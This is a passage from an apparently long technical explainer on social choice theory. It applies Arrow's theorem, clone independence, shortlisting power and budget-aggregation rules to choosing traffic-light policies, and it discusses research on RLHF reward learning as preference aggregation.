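Wilson's theorem assumes an unrestricted domain, so it doesn't automatically cover the 102 combinations. But they still include all 12 combinations that produce a majority cycle, because a cycle among three voters requires disagreement on every pair of policies. Removing rejected policies therefore raises the share of combinations that are cyclic from about 6% to about 12%.

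For a simple case, the surviving cycle is enough to prove Wilson's conclusion directly. Suppose the three groups vote as blocs under a rule that satisfies independence, treats all policies alike and never declares a tie. Since no preference is unanimous, every comparison sets one group against the other two. To describe the rule completely, it is enough to say which groups win when they stand alone:

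- If none does, the rule is majority voting among the blocs, and the city's ballots produce a cycle.
- If all three do, the same ballots produce the reverse cycle.
- If exactly one does, that group is on the winning side of every comparison and is a dictator.
- If exactly two do, the third group is on the losing side of every comparison and is an inverse dictator.

There is a partial argument for larger electorates. Suppose two residents always submit exactly opposite rankings. Then no policy is ever rejected by everyone, so the other residents can vote in any way. Each opponent's ballot determines the other's, so we can leave one of them out and apply Wilson's theorem to everyone else. A rule for all the surviving combinations must also cover these, and for these it must be one of Wilson's three kinds, provided that the ballots can still affect each pair. Wilson's theorem suggests that the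 same person dictates in all the remaining cases, but this argument doesn't prove it.

Majority voting can avoid Arrow's impossibility because of how people's preferences are structured. With two objectives and linear weights, it satisfies every condition of the theorem except unrestricted domain, whether or not the list includes dominated policies.

In such cases, a voter can count as a dictator in Arrow's sense without having more power than anyone else. If the city knew in advance that group 3 would always be in the middle, group 3 would be a dictator even though every vote had the same weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a committee member who has no opinions and copies whoever sits closest. On a committee of three, he is always on the winning side, so he counts as a dictator even though he has no power.

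### What if the ranking may contain more ties?

Arrow's second condition requires ties to be transitive, so if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A must tie with C. One could drop this and require only that strict preferences be transitive. Suppose a city divides a long list of options into batches, chooses from each, and then chooses among the survivors. Charles Plott showed in 1973 that the weaker requirement is enough to guarantee the same result however the city forms the batches.

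Amartya Sen proved in 1969 that some rules meet this weaker requirement and all of Arrow's other conditions, though he noted that his own example was not generally attractive. In the same year Allan Gibbard explained why by showing that every such rule has an oligarchy, a fixed group of voters. If all its members strictly prefer one policy to another, the collective ranking places that policy strictly higher. Each member also has a veto, because the collective ranking never places a policy strictly above one that the member strictly prefers to it.

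If groups 1 and 2 are the city's oligarchs, they agree only that B is better than C, so B ranks above C and A ties with both. A and B are equally acceptable, and group 3's opinions have no effect. The supermajority rule that required more than 65 votes for a change ranked these three policies the same way.

One remedy is to require anonymity, meaning that the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. No fixed group smaller than the whole electorate can then keep its privileges, so every voter must be an oligarch. This leaves Sen's Pareto-extension rule, which ranks one policy strictly above another only if every voter prefers it and treats all other pairs as ties.

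Once the city has removed every unanimously rejected policy, the rule ties every remaining pair. When residents rank the remaining policies, A, B, C and D, the rule returns all four, so the vote doesn't narrow the list.

Conitzer and colleagues conclude that avoiding dictators, oligarchies and vetoes requires weakening independence of irrelevant alternatives. How serious a loss this is depends on the reason for wanting independence. Arrow argued that nobody can observe preferences about options that aren't available. That reason doesn't apply to the city's shortlist, where every policy is available and the residents rank them all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political scientist Gerry Mackie objects to the condition on similar grounds. In the 2000 US presidential election, independence would forbid using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to compare George W. Bush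 with Al Gore, even though Nader was on the ballot.

A better reason to want independence is that rules without it tend to reward voters for misreporting their preferences. Giving up independence also leaves many rules to choose from, and they can disagree badly. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which the Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs each put a different option first.

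### Does the theorem limit AI alignment?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. Mishra treats the people who make the comparisons as voters and the model's outputs as options. By Arrow's theorem, any rule for combining their preferences that satisfies Pareto, independence and transitivity must give one person all the power. He concludes that no unique voting rule can train such systems while respecting democratic norms. (He also uses Sen's theorem on individual rights to argue that no system can respect everyone's private preferences.)

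His illustration has the same structure as the traffic example, with blocs of 30%, 45% and 25% whose rankings form a cycle. Plurality elects the favourite of the 45% bloc, while eliminating the last-placed option and transferring its votes elects the favourite of the 30% bloc. (The paper reports these two results the wrong way round.)

The conclusion about uniqueness doesn't follow directly from Arrow's theorem. No rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, but many may meet most of them, and uniqueness fails only because people can disagree about which condition to give up. Mishra also describes democratic norms as treating each participant equally. That condition, called anonymity, is much stronger than Arrow's requirement that there be no dictator. He acknowledges in a footnote that a process controlled by two people would meet Arrow's requirement and still be undemocratic. One of his recommendations,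 that developers should publish the voting rule they use, still holds despite these objections.

Another difficulty is whether the people who compare answers are really voting. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, list the differences:

| | Standard voting theory | Learning from human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed, finite list | An endless range of prompts and answers, from which people see samples |
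| Participants | A fixed set of voters, who often rank everything | Evaluators who each compare a few pairs and may not represent the population |
| Result | A winner or a few winners | A score for any answer, including unseen ones |

Because of these differences, Dai and Fleisig think the conditions need to be reformulated before anyone applies them. They also warn against naively concluding that Arrow's theorem makes direct public input untenable, because the desirable conditions depend on the decision.

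Their reformulation of the Condorcet condition changes its meaning by replacing majority preference with average utility. It says that if one option has a higher average utility than another across the population, it should get a higher score. In the traffic example, A has an average utility of 5.12 and D has 5, so A must score higher, even though 60 of the 100 residents prefer D.

A vote on a shortlist of policies fits the left column of the table almost exactly. The list is fixed and short, each resident can rank all of it, and the city runs one policy. Arrow's theorem therefore applies more directly to this vote than to the training method Mishra had in mind. Conitzer and colleagues point out that the options are hard to define when aligning a language model, since they could be network settings, single answers or probability distributions over answers. Computing a shortlist first removes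 that difficulty, though somebody has to draw up the list.

### Can a learned reward respect unanimity and majorities?

A city might still prefer to learn from samples by asking residents to compare a few pairs of policies, fitting a reward model to their answers and running the policy with the highest score. Recent work tests this approach against two conditions. Pareto optimality requires that if everybody prefers one option to another, the preferred option gets a higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's preferences form a ranking without cycles, the scores reproduce that ranking.

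Every standard rule in ordinary voting satisfies Pareto optimality. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, showed that standard reward learning can fail both Pareto optimality and majority consistency. In their model, each option has a list of measured features, and both the voters' utilities and the learned reward are weighted sums of those features. The learning method picks the reward with the smallest total penalty for disagreeing with voters' comparisons, and larger disagreements get larger penalties. Both conditions can fail for a broad class of penalties, including the usual one. Replacing individual preferences with majority preferences restores majority consistency, but then Pareto optimality fails. Ge and colleagues found a rule that satisfies both conditions, based on how many rivals each option beats head to head, but it doesn't minimise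 a penalty in the usual way.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that both conditions can still fail when rewards are more flexible than weighted sums. This can happen when the reward is a polynomial of any degree fixed in advance. Pareto optimality can also fail when the reward is a small neural network with one hidden layer, a fixed width and bounded parameters.

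Their polynomial example needs only two features and three voters, two of whom care only about the first feature and one only about the second. The two sides agree on just one pair of options, with everyone preferring (δ, δ) to (0, 0) for a tiny positive δ. The other options are placed so that the reward that best fits the disputed comparisons falls when either feature rises. That reward scores (0, 0) above (δ, δ), against everyone's preference. This mistake adds almost nothing to the training loss, because the two options are so close together that their scores barely differ.

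If the two features are the city's objectives, the learned reward has ranked a dominated policy above the policy that dominates it. Removing rejected policies beforehand does help here, because if no remaining policy is unanimously preferred to another, the final choice can't violate Pareto optimality, however badly the reward was fitted. The city loses this protection if it then trains a new policy on the same reward, because training may produce a policy that all the residents would reject.

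Hollender and Kraiczy also found conditions on the data that prevent the failure. For weighted-sum rewards, and under further assumptions, Pareto optimality holds if the compared options differ in every direction equally often and always by the same distance. Real comparisons are unlikely to be this regular, and majority consistency can fail even when they are. The paper's main application treats written principles as the voters, which leaves it open to the objection that Hayes and colleagues raised against treating objectives as agents.

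When the majority's preferences are cyclic, majority consistency imposes no requirement, but the reward model still has to assign scores. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, explain why no scores can fit such preferences. In the usual model, the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one option to the other. If 65% prefer A to B, A's score must exceed B's by ln(65/35), or about 0.62. By the same calculation, B's score must exceed C's by 1.10 and C's must exceed A's by 0.41. But the differences around the cycle must add up to zero, and these add up to about 2.12.

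The model's best fit is therefore imperfect. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed, in work that Ge and colleagues discuss, that an unrestricted reward fitted in this way ranks options as the Borda count does. In the city example, it would choose B from the first three policies. Learning a reward therefore doesn't get around Arrow's theorem. Like the Borda count, it violates independence, even though nobody chose to give that condition up.

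Dong and colleagues also show that how much disagreement appears depends on how detailed the model's description of the options is. If the description doesn't distinguish two options, the model must give them the same score, and a cycle that includes both no longer shows up. A finer description loses less information but reveals more cycles. In experiments with simulated preferences and with real data on jokes, sushi and chatbot dialogues, the overall fit was often best at an intermediate level of detail.

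Similarly, the city's cycle disappeared when the city stopped measuring quiet, but the residents who cared most about noise could no longer express that concern.

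## How much does the outcome depend on which policies are put to the vote?

Residents vote on a shortlist of policies from the Pareto front, and whoever draws up the shortlist can often decide the result just by choosing which policies to include.

In the traffic example, whoever makes the list can decide the winner by leaving off one policy. A, B and C form a majority cycle, so if the city has only those three, dropping C makes A win, dropping A makes B win, and dropping B makes C win. This happens under any voting rule that follows the majority when two policies remain. McKelvey's chains of majority votes give similar power to whoever controls the proposals, but the list-maker needs only one round of voting.

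Adding a policy can also change the winner. B won the Borda count among A, B and C with 110 points. Suppose the engineers train A′, a near-copy of A that scores 9.2 on speed, 4.6 on quiet and 1.2 on safety. Its scores also add up to 15, so it is Pareto-optimal like the others. Group 1 now ranks the policies A, A′, B, C, group 2 ranks them B, C, A, A′, and group 3 ranks them C, A′, A, B. A wins with 180 points, ahead of B and C with 145 each and A′ with 130. No one has changed their ranking of A, B and C, but each of these policies gains a point from every ballot that places it above A′. A gains 75 points this way, and B gains only 35.

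If the list-maker adds D instead of A′, D wins with 200 points. The same residents, with the same voting rule, elect B, A or D depending on which policies are listed.

### Clones and split votes

Two policies are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other, in either order. A and A′ are clones on these ballots. In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed that a voting rule should be independent of clones, meaning that adding or removing a clone should not affect whether one of the clones wins or whether any other option wins.

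The near-copy helped A under Borda, but under plurality a clone usually hurts its own side by splitting the vote. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Oregon's 1934 election for governor. Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne and then ran as an independent. Zimmerman got 95,519 votes and Dunne got 86,923, so the Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677.

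Adding A′, a near-copy of A, could make A lose under plurality. Suppose 10 of the 40 members of group 1 care a little less about quiet than their neighbours and put A′ first. B then wins with 35 votes, against 30 for A, 25 for C and 10 for A′. Without A′, A would have beaten B by 40 to 35. An opponent of A therefore has a reason to propose a near-copy of it under plurality, and a supporter has a reason to do so under Borda. Tideman recalled winning a school election after nominating his opponent's best friend.

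Some rules, including instant runoff, ranked pairs and the Schulze rule, are independent of clones, though ranked pairs is fully so only with a suitable way of breaking ties. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes to the next choice on each ballot. Ranked pairs takes the head-to-head results from largest margin to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. The Schulze rule compares options by the strongest chains of majority victories between them. *Cloning in Elections* (2014) reports that the only well-known rule to pass Tideman's test was the single transferable vote, which is the same as instant runoff when there is one winner. Because that rule can eliminate a Condorcet winner, Tideman devised ranked pairs, which always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one.

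With the groups' original ballots, the rules give these winners:

| Shortlist | Plurality | Borda | Instant runoff | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A | A |
| A, A′, B, C | A | A | A | A |
| A, B, C, D | A | D | A | D |

Instant runoff gives the same result every time, but only because it eliminates D immediately. No voter ranks D first, even though D beats each of the other policies head to head. Ranked pairs elects D whenever D is on the list, and adding the near-copy doesn't change its result. D isn't a clone of any other policy, so the result may reasonably change when D is added. Under ranked pairs, whoever draws up the list can still change the result, but only by leaving D out.

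Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding near-copies of options can also significantly change the reward that the standard method learns from comparisons. One might expect this of a method that can rank options as Borda does. The paper's fix is to weight each option according to its similarity to the others, which requires somebody to define similarity.

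### Picking policies that represent the front

A city could leave the selection to a formula. Boehmer and Wittmann (2025), in *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization*, treat shortlisting as a multiwinner election, the kind that fills several seats at once. The policies are the candidates, the objectives are the voters, and the result is a list of k policies. They compare three ways of scoring a list S drawn from a front F:

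- **Uniformity** is the smallest distance between two listed policies, min Σᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ| over all pairs x, y in S. Higher is better, so this measure avoids redundant choices.
- **Coverage** looks at how far each policy on the front is from the nearest listed one and takes the worst case, which is max over a in F of min over s in S of Σᵢ |aᵢ − sᵢ|. Lower is better, because then every policy has a similar one on the list.
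- **Directed coverage**, which is their own proposal, replaces the distance in coverage with Σᵢ max(aᵢ − sᵢ, 0). It counts only the objectives on which the listed policy is worse than the policy it stands for.

If the Pareto front consists of (1, 0) and (0, 0.01) and the list has room for only one policy, the two are equally good choices under coverage. Directed coverage is meant to fix this. It selects (1, 0), which is only 0.01 worse on the second objective and 1 better on the first.

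The choice of formula can decide which policy wins the vote. In the traffic example, A, B and C are each 16 points from one another and 8 points from D. If the city wants a list of two, uniformity selects two of A, B and C, while coverage selects D and any one of the others, and D then wins. Directed coverage gives the same result as coverage here because every policy's scores add up to 15, so switching from one policy to another gains exactly as much on some objectives as it loses on others.

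The winner also depends on the units of measurement, even if the policies and the residents' opinions of them stay the same. Suppose the engineers double the numbers on the safety scale. A and C are then 24 points apart and the other two pairs of corners are 20 apart, so selecting for uniformity puts A and C on the list, and C wins the vote. If they double the speed scale instead, the list is A and B, and A wins. If they double the quiet scale, the list is B and C, and B wins.

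Boehmer and Wittmann test the measures against five requirements. In the table, one policy's lead over another is the sum of its margins on the objectives where it is ahead.

| Requirement | Uniformity | Coverage | Directed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity: a listed policy stays listed if it improves | No | No | Yes |
| Split-proofness: replacing a policy with two very close copies never puts both on the list or otherwise disturbs it | Yes | No | No |
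| Extremism monotonicity: a listed policy with the highest or lowest score on an objective stays listed if that score becomes more extreme | Yes | No | No |
| Standout consistency: a policy is listed if its smallest lead over any other exceeds every lead that another has over it | No | No | Yes |
| Outlier consistency: a policy is listed if it is further from every other policy than any two of the others are from each other | No | Yes | No |

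The failures of monotonicity would be hard to defend in public. An engineer could make a listed policy safer without making it slower or louder, and the policy could then drop off the list because the improvement moved it closer to another policy. The failures of split-proofness bring back the problem of near-copies. All three measures avoid listing exact duplicates, but the two coverage measures may list two almost identical policies if each represents a different part of the front.

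Finding the best list is fast with two objectives, because the policies then lie in order along a curve. With three or more objectives, it is NP-hard for all three measures, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly as the number of policies grows. Three objectives allow a Pareto front to be a flat plane on which no point dominates another, as the traffic front is, so it can contain the difficult arrangements of points known from two-dimensional geometry. If objectives record only a pass or a fail, the problem is easy again for any fixed number of them, because d such objectives can distinguish at most 2^d policies.

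This difficulty is manageable for a city with a few hundred policies. Boehmer and Wittmann computed the best lists exactly for 19 test fronts, although they first shortlisted the six largest fronts to 200 randomly chosen policies each. Six of the 19 fronts came from simulated agents trained by reinforcement learning on two objectives. The table gives the averages for these simulated-agent fronts when the list contained 10% of the policies, with the best of the three methods set to 100 on each front.

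| Method used to pick the list | Uniformity (higher is better) | Coverage (lower is better) | Directed coverage (lower is better) | Average sum of scores (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformity | 100 | 132 | 235 | 97.2 |
| Coverage | 61 | 100 | 182 | 97.6 |
| Directed coverage | 39 | 347 | 100 | 100 |

The differences are large, so a city can't treat the measures as interchangeable. Directed coverage leaves some policies more than three times as far from the list as coverage does. In return, it tends to list policies with slightly higher total scores, but a total score weights every objective equally, and how to weight the objectives is one of the questions the residents were supposed to settle.

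None of these measures uses the residents' preferences, because the "voters" are speed, quiet and safety. Hayes and colleagues object that objectives are not agents, but this matters less here than when objectives are used to choose the winner, because Boehmer and Wittmann use them only to judge which policies are alike. Still, the list may include several policies from a part of the front that nobody likes and only one from the part that residents actually disagree about. The city could replace the objectives with each group's utilities, and Boehmer and Wittmann mention objectives that stand for human evaluators. But the city would then need to know those utilities before the vote, and the formulas would still not account for the size of each group.

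### Picking policies for every view of fairness

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, start from the stakeholders. They argue that handing people a whole Pareto front gives them no guidance on how to weigh the trade-offs and is usually too expensive to compute. Their alternative is a small portfolio of policies that covers a range of views about how to combine people's utilities. If the N stakeholders have positive utilities x₁ to x_N, the generalized mean with parameter p is

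M_p = ((x₁ᵖ + … + x_Nᵖ)/N)^(1/p)

The p-mean of the stakeholders' utilities, M_p, is their ordinary average at p = 1. As p falls, low utilities count for more. M_p approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the utility of the worst-off stakeholder as p approaches minus infinity. A portfolio has quality α if, for every p from minus infinity to 1, one of its policies achieves at least α times the highest possible M_p.

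The algorithm relies on the fact that M_p never falls as p rises. It works as follows:

1. Start at p = −ln N / ln(1/α). At this point, M_p is at most 1/α times the lowest utility, so the best policy here is also good enough for every lower p.
2. Search for a higher value b such that the current policy's score at its own p, or at some later point already checked, is at least α times the best possible score at b. Since both scores can only rise with p, the policy is good enough everywhere in between.
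3. Find the best policy for b, add it, and repeat until b reaches 1.

Each search that stops short of 1 raises the best possible score by a factor of at least 1/√α. If the largest possible reward is κ times the smallest, the total rise is at most a factor of κ, so the portfolio needs at most on the order of ln κ / ln(1/α) policies. The number of stakeholders doesn't appear in this bound. With κ = 100 and α = 0.9, the limit works out to almost 90 policies, but no portfolio in the experiments had more than ten.

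Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxi serving four routes, simulated aid to 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster, and a real maternal health programme in India, where a policy decides which women get a call from a health worker. They also tried a cheaper version that fixes the number of policies in advance and places each new p where the portfolio seems weakest. These are the results for the largest portfolios, where a search means finding the best policy for one value of p:

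| Setting | Policies | Quality (and searches), main algorithm | Quality (and searches), cheaper version | Quality, random policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 5 | 1.000 (62) | .921 (5) | .627 |
| Health calls | 7 | 1.000 (69) | .990 (7) | .667 |
| Taxi | 10 | .99 (144) | .92 (10) | .60 |

Two policies were enough to reach a quality of .982 in the health programme. In the taxi results, quality rose to .97 with three policies but fell to .87 with eight, below the target of .9 for that portfolio. Kim and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the learning algorithm. The guarantee holds only if each search finds the best policy.

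A portfolio can score well on quality and still be a poor set of options to vote on. In the traffic example, D gives every resident a utility of 5, so its M_p is 5 for every p. The highest average that any policy achieves is A's 5.12, so D alone is a portfolio of quality .976. If the city asked for .95, the algorithm would stop after one policy very close to D. That policy may well be a sensible compromise, but residents would have nothing to vote on. The guarantee covers people who disagree about p but count everyone's utility equally. It doesn't ensure that group 1 gets an option anything like A, and residents who vote for what suits them aren't choosing a value of p.

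### Limiting the list-maker's power

A city can publish its selection rule, including the units and the length of the list, before anyone sees the Pareto front. Outsiders can then repeat the calculation, and the list-maker can't adjust the rule to favour a particular policy once the front is known. The rule may still be arbitrary, as the three safety, speed and quiet scales were. Engineers who know roughly what the groups want can also predict which list a rule will produce.

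If ballots rank every policy, the city can also recount them with each losing policy removed to check whether the result changes. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, did this for 1,070 local elections in Scotland, using only the ballots that ranked every candidate. In 98% of these elections, removing a losing candidate could not have changed the result under ranked pairs. The figure was 93% for instant runoff, 84% for Borda and 68% for plurality. However, a recount can't show how an unlisted policy would have affected the result.

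Stakeholders could nominate the policies. If each group in the city nominates its favourite, the list is A, B and C, which leaves out D, everybody's second choice. Ranked pairs then elects A, which group 2 likes least. Group 2 would do better to nominate D instead of B, because D beats both A and C and gives the group a utility of 5 rather than the 3.8 it gets from A.

Rey, Endriss and de Haan (2020), in *Shortlisting Rules and Incentives in an End-to-End Model for Participatory Budgeting*, show how general this problem is. They study cities where residents propose projects and then vote on which to fund. In their simplest case, there is money for one project, and two residents can each think of only one, but each would prefer the other's. The resident whose project would win does better by not proposing it, because the other project is then funded. No reasonable pair of shortlisting and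 voting rules avoids this. Showing everyone all the proposals before they decide what to nominate removes this incentive, but others remain. In a second example, a resident withholds a project that everybody wants, which frees votes for two of her other favourites.

*Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (2026) summarises a related theorem by Dutta and colleagues about candidates who may withdraw. If no candidate has a vote, only a dictatorial rule ensures that every candidate is always content to stand when the others do. If some candidates are also voters, other rules can achieve this too. When the candidates are policies, the groups that sponsor them care whether they stand. Berker and colleagues found a more hopeful case. If candidates care about one another only according to who is a clone of whom, any rule that is independent of clones makes standing each candidate's best choice,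 whatever the others do.

Clone-resistant rules guarantee protection against near-copies of an option only when every voter ranks the copies next to each other. Delemazure proves that no rule that follows the majority when only two options remain can extend the full guarantee to near-clones, which almost all voters rank next to each other. Suppose 50 voters rank three options x, y, z, another 50 rank them z, y, x, and one ranks them x, z, y. Then y and z are clones, and x and y are clones for all but one voter. If x wins, y should win once x is removed, but z beats y by 51 to 50. If y or z wins, the other should win once the winner is removed, but x beats either of them by 51 to 50.

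A weaker requirement is that the city can remove at least one of the two near-clones without changing the outcome. With four or more options, instant runoff, ranked pairs and the Schulze rule also fail this requirement, even when only a tiny share of voters ranks another option between the two.

In practice, instant runoff and ranked pairs still do better than Borda and plurality. Delemazure looked at pairs that at least 80% of voters, but not all, ranked together. In Scotland, instant runoff and ranked pairs met the full requirement for 94% of such pairs, compared with 84% for Borda and plurality. In a second dataset, groups of five people ranked four statements that a language model had written from their opinions. The figures there were 85% for instant runoff, 83% for ranked pairs, 71% for Borda and 73% for plurality. More than a third of these lists of statements contained perfect clones,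 about twice as many as random rankings would produce. A list of policies trained with slightly different settings could well contain clones too.

Independence of clones also doesn't restrict which clone wins. Berker and colleagues give an example with 12 voters in which instant runoff elects one of two clones although nine voters prefer the other. They propose treating each set of clones as a single option, applying the voting rule to these sets, and then applying it again within the winning set. A city could use this method to choose a type of policy first and then the best version of it.

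A voting rule can only elect a policy that is on the list, so whoever makes the list influences the outcome. To remove that influence entirely, residents would have to vote on something other than finished policies.

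## Can stakeholders vote on priorities or single decisions instead of whole policies?

A city could let residents vote on priorities or single decisions and have a computer assemble the policy, so nobody has to draw up a shortlist. Residents could vote on how much speed, quiet and safety should count, and the city would run the best policy for the agreed weights. That policy would be Pareto-optimal, but it may be a strange one. Residents could instead vote on what the lights should do in each situation, and the city would run the policy made up of the winning actions. However, every resident may prefer the same alternative to that policy.

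### From weights to a policy

At the residents' average weights (.335 for speed, .36 for quiet and .305 for safety), A scores 5.12, B 5.10, D 5 and C 4.78, so the city runs A. With linear utilities, averaging the weights selects the policy with the highest average utility, so the result depends on the scale of each resident's utility.

A graph of two objectives shows which policies a vote on weights can reach. Plot each policy's return on one objective against its return on the other. For given weights, all returns of equal value lie on a straight line, and changing the weights tilts the line. The best policy is the last one the line touches as it moves outward. If the Pareto front bulges outward, every point on it has a line that touches it without cutting into the set of achievable returns, and the slope of that line gives the weights at which the point is optimal. With three objectives,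 the line becomes a plane.

Luo and Pappas prove an exact version of this for problems with finitely many states and actions. They judge policies by long-run averages and assume that every policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states. Each Pareto-optimal corner of the front is then the best policy for some strictly positive weights.

A vote on weights cannot select a policy that lies in a dent in the Pareto frontier. Suppose again that the city refuses to run lights that randomise and can choose only among (9,1), (4,4) and (1,9). At any weights that sum to one, (4,4) is worth 4, while the values of the other two policies average 5, so at least one of them is worth 5 or more. (4,4) therefore never wins, although a resident who judges the lights by their worst score would like it best.

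Flat parts of the front cause a similar problem. The traffic front is a flat triangle with D in the middle. At any weights, D is worth 5 and A, B and C average 5, so D can only tie for first place, and only when each objective gets exactly a third. D beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote, but it can win a vote on weights only through a tie-break. The same can happen to a single person whose utility isn't linear. Luo and Pappas show that such a person's best policy may mix as many deterministic policies as there are objectives.

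The engineers also keep some of the influence they had as list-makers, because a weight's effect depends on the scale it applies to. If they double the numbers on the safety scale and residents don't adjust their weights, C is worth 7.5, B 6.6 and A 5.4, and the city runs C.

### Combining the weights

Weights that sum to one have the same form as shares of a budget, so the city can borrow from research on participatory budgeting, in which residents propose how to divide public money. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) starts with the main weakness of averaging, which is that a voter who wants a 60/40 split between two projects may propose 100/0 to pull the average towards 60/40.

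Two residents are enough to do this in the city. A is worth more than B exactly when speed gets more than a third of the weight. If two members of group 2 report 0 for speed, .6 for quiet and .4 for safety, instead of their true .1, .5 and .4, the average weight on speed falls from .335 to .333, just under a third, and their favourite, B, wins.

With only two objectives, the city can avoid this by using the median of the residents' weights on speed, which selects the median voter's favourite policy. A resident whose true weight is below the median can change the median only by raising it, which moves it further from what she wants, and a resident above the median can only lower it.

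With three objectives, the medians needn't sum to one, and the city's are .4, .4 and .4. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) studies the simplest fix, which is to rescale the medians so that they do. In the city's case, each objective then gets a third and all four policies tie at 5, so the vote doesn't choose between them.

*Allocating Public Goods via the Midpoint Rule* (Lindner, Nehring and Puppe, 2008) studies a rule that picks the allocation with the smallest total distance to all the ballots. The distance between two allocations is half the sum of their absolute differences on each item. For the city, this gives .4, .4 and .2. The three medians add up to 1.2, which is .2 too much, and taking the excess from safety adds least to the total distance.

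Freeman and colleagues propose a rule called independent markets. It is equivalent to a game in which each voter gets one credit for each objective and spends it only if that objective's weight is still too low for them. Each objective's final weight is its share of all the credits spent. In the city, group 1 spends on speed and quiet, group 2 on quiet and safety, and group 3 on speed and safety. Speed gets 65 credits, quiet 75 and safety 60, which gives weights of .325, .375 and .3.

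| Rule | Speed | Quiet | Safety | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | .335 | .36 | .305 | A (5.12, against 5.10 for B) |
| Rescaled medians | .333 | .333 | .333 | All four tie at 5 |
| Midpoint | .4 | .4 | .2 | A (5.8, against 5 for B and D) |
| Independent markets | .325 | .375 | .3 | B (5.20, against 5.10 for A) |

The same honest ballots therefore elect A, elect B or leave a tie, so the city still has to choose a rule.

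Independent markets and the midpoint rule (with suitable tie-breaking) are what Freeman and colleagues call moving-phantom mechanisms. For n voters, each mechanism adds n + 1 imaginary ballots, or phantoms, to each objective and takes the median of the real and imaginary ballots. All phantoms start at zero and rise until the medians sum to one. They rise together at equal spacing in independent markets and one at a time in the midpoint rule.

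Under every rule in this family, voters who care only about the distance between the result and their own ideal can't gain by lying. The proof splits the effect of a lie into two steps. First, with the phantoms held fixed, a lie can only move each median away from the liar's ideal. Then the phantoms move so that the medians sum to one again, which may bring the result closer to her ideal, but by no more than the first step moved it away.

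Residents who vote on weights care about the policy, however, and the distance between the resulting weights and their ideal is a poor guide to how much they will like it. Under independent markets, honest ballots elect B, which group 1 values at 4.6, against 6.6 for A. Suppose six members of group 1 report .55, .35 and .1 instead of .5, .4 and .1. The result moves to about .335, .356 and .309. Its distance from their ideal rises from .40 to .42, but A wins because speed now has more than a third of the weight. If only five of them misreport, A and B tie exactly, so a sixth can decide the outcome alone. The truthfulness theorem still holds, but it applies to voters who want to minimize distance, and these voters want the policy they value more.

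The midpoint rule has the same limitation. Lindner and colleagues prove that it is strategy-proof when preferences depend only on distance, and give counterexamples for other single-peaked preferences. They also show that, if each voter supports whichever of two allocations is closer to their ballot, an allocation is a midpoint exactly when no neighbouring allocation beats it by majority. Even so, the rule gives the city A, which 60 residents would replace with C.

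Fair weights don't guarantee a fair policy either. If 100 voters want all the money for one project and 99 want it all for another, the midpoint rule gives everything to the first. Freeman and colleagues therefore ask for proportionality, meaning that when every voter wants to fund just one project, each project's share of the money equals its share of the voters. The independent markets rule has this property. Suppose groups 1, 2 and 3 care only about speed, quiet and safety respectively. A proportional rule sets the weights at .40, .35 and .25, and the city runs A, whose safety score of 1 is the lowest of the four policies. Group 3 gets the policy it likes least, even though a quarter of a budget would have paid for something it wants.

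Independent markets can even select a policy that every resident likes less than another available one. Suppose half the residents report weights of (.8, .2, 0) and the other half report (.8, 0, .2). The rule returns (.6, .2, .2), although (.8, .1, .1) is closer to both ballots. If the available policies score (10, 0, 0) and (7, 5, 5), the second wins by 6.2 to 6 under the returned weights, but every resident values the first at 8 and the second at 6.6. Taking the mean of the ballots avoids this, because it selects the policy with the highest average utility, and no other policy can be better than that one for everyone.

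Freeman and colleagues prove that the one-at-a-time rule is the only moving-phantom mechanism that always gives a Pareto-optimal division, though the proof requires at least n² alternatives for n voters, far more objectives than a city would use. A fairer truthful rule outside this family seems unlikely. In *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, De Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024) found truthful rules that aren't moving-phantom mechanisms, but they also showed that the known limits on how close moving-phantom mechanisms can get to a fair division apply to every truthful rule that is continuous and treats all voters and all alternatives alike.

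A rule that people can manipulate in theory may still work tolerably well. Puppe and Rollmann had 120 people, in groups of five, divide 100 units among three projects. Each participant was assigned an ideal division and earned more the closer the result came to it. Half the groups used the mean and half used rescaled medians, for 288 decisions each. Under the mean, participants tended to submit extreme ballots when they could easily see that this would earn them more, and no decision matched the one that honest ballots would have produced. Under rescaled medians, 39 decisions matched it, and 13% achieved the highest possible total payoff, which no decision under the mean did.

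Participants can also gain by lying under rescaled medians. In one set-up, a participant whose ideal was (20, 20, 60) could get that result by reporting (35, 35, 30), whereas honest ballots gave (12.5, 12.5, 75). No participant successfully exploited such an opportunity. But payoffs depended on the distance between the result and each participant's ideal, so the experiment doesn't show how people vote when a small change in the weights can switch the whole policy.

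### Voting on one situation at a time

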